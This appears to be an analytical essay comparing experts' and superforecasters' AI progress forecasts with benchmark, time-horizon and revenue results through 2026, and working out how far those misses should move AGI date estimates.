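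The programming test has two outcomes because Todd reports 53%, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The set of problems changes over time, which may account for the difference. Either way, AI reached the level forecast for 2030 almost as soon as the survey had closed. The advance was modest, though. One reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five solved. Earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added two that no other model had solved.

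AI came close to the time-horizon forecasts for the end of 2026 while panellists were still answering the survey. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, which is about ten months at METR's long-run rate of seven months per doubling and five months at the recent rate of 3.6. The 2030 forecast makes sense only if progress was about to slow sharply.

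In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who had read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. The ranking is less reliable than the figures in the table because the leaders made their forecasts in interviews and essays, often without a clear threshold, so Todd had to judge how close they came. He also has his own forecasts to defend, though he is open about his misses.

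Researchers in earlier surveys had also underestimated AI progress. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022, AI researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

Superforecasters may even have predicted too late a date for AI to overtake them. The median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* because the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, while the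 models have kept improving. The forecast is still open, since it was that AI would beat superforecasters, not just match them.

### Where slower forecasts held up

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. He wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while.

Longer-term economic forecasts are also modest, though nobody can score them yet. Economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14% chance in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The full paper of the same title compares five groups, from academic economists to employees of AI companies. The median respondent in every group expects big advances in AI by 2030 but forecasts US growth of only 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-term forecast.

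Other measures of AI use have exceeded expectations. Most forecasters thought people would use AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Revenue grew faster than even *AI 2027* had depicted. The largest AI company in that scenario has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual figure that month was about $65 billion. So the forecasters who expected small economic effects were right about the economy as a whole, but many of them underestimated how much customers would pay for AI.

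### Forecasters who were not too slow

Some forecasters did not underestimate progress on the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey at the start of 2025. They were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040.

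Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning research. Their forecast was 7 percentage points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test on which *AI 2027* had also overestimated scores, 13 points too low on a test of computer use, and 20 points too low on a test of hacking. They badly underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when it came to $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure explains some of that error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

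A group that expects AGI early forecast 2025 well, which could count in favour of early dates. But within the group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse than people who expected them later, though the difference was too small to mean much. This can happen because, as Epoch AI explains, a forecaster may expect benchmark scores to rise sharply and still put AGI decades away if she thinks benchmarks measure little of what AGI needs.

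### From an early benchmark to an earlier AGI date

How much should the panel's record move its own AGI date? FrontierMath allows a calculation. Counting from August 2025, the median expert expected 75% after 64 months. AI had passed that level by September 2026, at most 13 months later:

64 ÷ 13 = 4.9

Progress was therefore at least 4.9 times as fast as forecast. When the institute asked the panel in spring 2026, the median forecast put AGI 24 years away. If progress toward AGI is also 4.9 times as fast as forecast, AGI will arrive just under five years after the survey, in 2031.

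The division assumes that progress on everything between today's AI and AGI will exceed expectations by as much as progress on one mathematics test did. Other assumptions give very different dates.

| What carries over from FrontierMath | Median date, if AGI comes before 2100 |
|---|---|
| All of the remaining path is 4.9 times as fast | 2031 |
| Half of it is, and the rest goes as forecast | 2040 |
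| A quarter of it is, and the rest goes as forecast | 2045 |
| AGI comes early by the same number of years (4¼), not by the same factor | 2046 |
| Nothing | 2050 |

No test score shows which row is right, but even the middle rows matter for a horizon of 10 to 15 years. If the conditional median is 2040, the overall chance of AGI by 2040 is half of 80%, or 40%, compared with about 22% on the panel's own figures.

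The choice of test matters as much. On LiveCodeBench Pro, experts expected a 33% score about 61 months after the survey opened, but by Todd's account AI passed that score within six weeks. That would make progress about 45 times as fast as forecast. Dividing 24 years by 45 gives a little over six months, so AGI would have been due by November 2026. A method that gives 2031 with one test and a date already past with another doesn't measure the distance to AGI. Picking a test because its result came early also guarantees a large factor. Using SWE-bench Verified would have moved the AI Digest group's dates later.

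### Does the error carry over?

The best reason to think long-range forecasts may also be too slow is that short-range forecasts have repeatedly erred in that direction. Researchers in 2022, the tournament's participants in the same year and the panel in 2025 all underestimated AI progress, on different tests and with different models. People who misjudge the pace of AI over one year probably rely on the same sense of pace when they think about 2050. Companies also use some of the skills these groups underestimated, especially programming, to build better AI.

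Todd believes he misjudged how test scores rise, a mistake that would bias near-term forecasts but has little bearing on AGI. Because progress follows a logarithmic curve at low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise by two points and expects another two the next year will forecast far too low, however well she understands what AI still lacks.

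The tests also mostly cover work that a computer can check, whereas AGI by the panel's definition must also do the work of managers, lawyers and teachers. Dwarkesh Patel has said that models are becoming more impressive at the pace predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful at the pace predicted by people who expect it later. The revenue figures count against his claim about usefulness, while the absence of a large effect on GDP supports it.

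Adjusting the panel's 2050 date because AI beat its forecasts for 2025 could also correct for the same error twice. Panellists gave that date in spring 2026, so they may already have allowed for the 2025 results. They are less likely to have allowed for later surprises, including the solution to a Millennium Prize problem that OpenAI published in September.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' scores on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The analysis covered risks rather than AGI dates, and it included questions about hydrogen and nuclear weapons. Still, it is a reason not to rely on short-term accuracy when choosing whose long-term forecasts to trust.

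On balance, the record supports a date earlier than 2050, but five or ten years earlier is much easier to defend than twenty. Twenty years earlier requires the parts of AGI without a good test to advance as fast as the parts that have one.

### Why many misses may count as one

Todd's comparison covers 18 months and several measures, but how much evidence it provides depends on whether the errors had separate causes.

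The four AI results from the 2022 tournament show what is at stake. Suppose someone had trusted the superforecasters and the AI experts equally. Averaging their answers, 20.5% and 46%, would have given her a 33% chance of AGI by 2050. She then learns how the four results turned out. If they were independent, she can multiply each group's four probabilities together:

AI experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 = 0.0020

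superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.000031

The experts' figure is about 65 times as large, so she should now favor their forecasts by 65 to 1, which raises her estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050 to nearly 46%. But if all four results had the same cause, they amount to roughly one test. The ratio should then be the fourth root of 65, or 2.8 to 1, and her estimate rises only to 39%.

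Statisticians have a formula for the cases in between:

effective number of tests = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between the errors. With a correlation of 0.7, the effective number of questions is about 1.4 whether there are eight questions or a hundred. A reader who has seen a few benchmarks from the same 18 months therefore learns almost nothing from more of them.

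A correlation that high is only a guess, but there are good reasons to expect a large one. Training models to reason at length raised scores in both mathematics and programming. Much the same training lengthened time horizons, and better coding agents brought in much of the revenue. Forecasters also had to judge whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that judgement affected all their answers. Todd says he often put his numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one, a single mistake that affected several rows of his results.

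Questions about household robots, work without checkable answers and economic growth would add more evidence about the panels, because those outcomes depend partly on things that better reasoning training doesn't supply. Results from 2028 would also add more than another ten tests from 2026.

The next batch of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. The AI experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters gave it 1%. If he has, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (99% compared with 91%).
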